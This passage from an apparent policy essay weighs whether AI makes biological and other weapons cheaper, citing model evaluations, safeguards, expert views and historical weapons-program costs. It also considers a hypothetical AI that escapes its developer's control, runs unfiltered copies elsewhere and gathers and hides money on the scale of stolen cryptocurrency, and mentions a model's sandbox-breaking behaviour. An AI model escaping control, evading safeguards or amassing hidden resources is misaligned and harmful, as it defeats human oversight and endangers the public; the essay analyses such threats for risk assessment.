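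Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again decided that it fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter article by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes results from the tests behind that decision. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to write a research plan with the model's help, and 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished without it. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for plans written with a slightly older model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it.

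These are companies' judgments about their own products. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, published by the research group MCNAIR, the reviewers asked Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. They knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

The tests are also beginning to cover work that an AI could do without a person. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI's newest tests include one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure, using harmless organisms, the model can carry out alone. A simulation leaves out most of the physical difficulties that made the novices fail, so a good score would be weaker evidence than a result from a real laboratory.

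Safeguards limit what customers can get from these models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's widely available version blocks most biology research tasks, and that organizations must apply for the less restricted one. Such filters would protect less against an AI that escaped its developer's control, because a copy could run elsewhere without them.

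### The "cheap weapons" argument

Some writers on AI policy think the historical cost figures will soon be out of date for some weapons. They argue that AI will have little effect on the cost of weapons that require expensive materials and factories, such as nuclear weapons, but could make weapons much cheaper where the main difficulty is that few people know how to make them. They also expect small groups to eventually be able to build models that only the richest companies can build now, because training a model of a given ability costs less every year as methods and chips improve.

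Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the spread of AI systems with the skills of virologists and hackers would lower the barriers for "rogue actors". They want governments to control advanced chips and the files that contain trained models, much as they control fissile material.

The 8 percent calculation supports the claim that nuclear weapons will stay expensive. The claim about other weapons depends partly on the example of Aum Shinrikyo, which supporters of the claim describe as having plenty of money and too little knowledge. That is true, but poor management and fear of the police also held Aum back. Good advice might have fixed some of Aum's faults, but only if Asahara had listened.

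Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies expertise and does not replace it. Playtech's *AI ar putea schimba regulile jocului în dezvoltarea armelor biologice* (2026), a Romanian article that reports her view, says the more immediate risk comes from states and well-funded organizations that already have scientists and laboratories. It also quotes the head of MI5, the British security service, as saying that AI could change the rules of the game for biological weapons. The two views are compatible, since a tool that mainly helps experts could still change a great deal.

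Anthropic's disclosures about its own users fit Lentzos's view. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that the people the company blocked were scientists. This is weak evidence, though, because a company can only report what it notices, and Anthropic said the work "could support" weapons development, which is also true of much legitimate research.

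If Lentzos is right, weapons will become cheaper mainly for governments that have already paid for laboratories and staff, and an AI without such backing would gain much less from its own expertise. The strongest evidence against her is how quickly models are improving. The models in the 2025 trial gave bad advice that newer ones do not, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

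### How large the sums are now

The claim that an AI could not gather and hide enough money sounds most convincing when the sums are huge. At today's prices, the Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 to $50 billion, depending on the index. Iraq's nuclear program cost perhaps $12 to $24 billion, Pakistan's spending up to its first weapon was perhaps $2 to $6 billion, and Iraq's chemical program cost about $2 billion. These conversions are rough, and so were the original estimates for Iraq and Pakistan.

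Such sums are no longer enormous for the largest companies. The Manhattan Project's cost would equal 5 to 8 percent of Amazon's 2024 sales, which were about $638 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the project's cost, 0.4 percent of American output, with investment in training AI models, which has doubled every year for nearly a decade.

Theft has also raised money on this scale. North Korean hackers stole $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 21 months, which is more than Iraq's chemical program would cost today and within the cost range for Pakistan's first weapon.

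The size of the sums alone therefore does not support the claim. This does not mean an AI could get or keep that much money. Owners, auditors and banks watch a company's money, and the hackers work for a government that will not arrest them.
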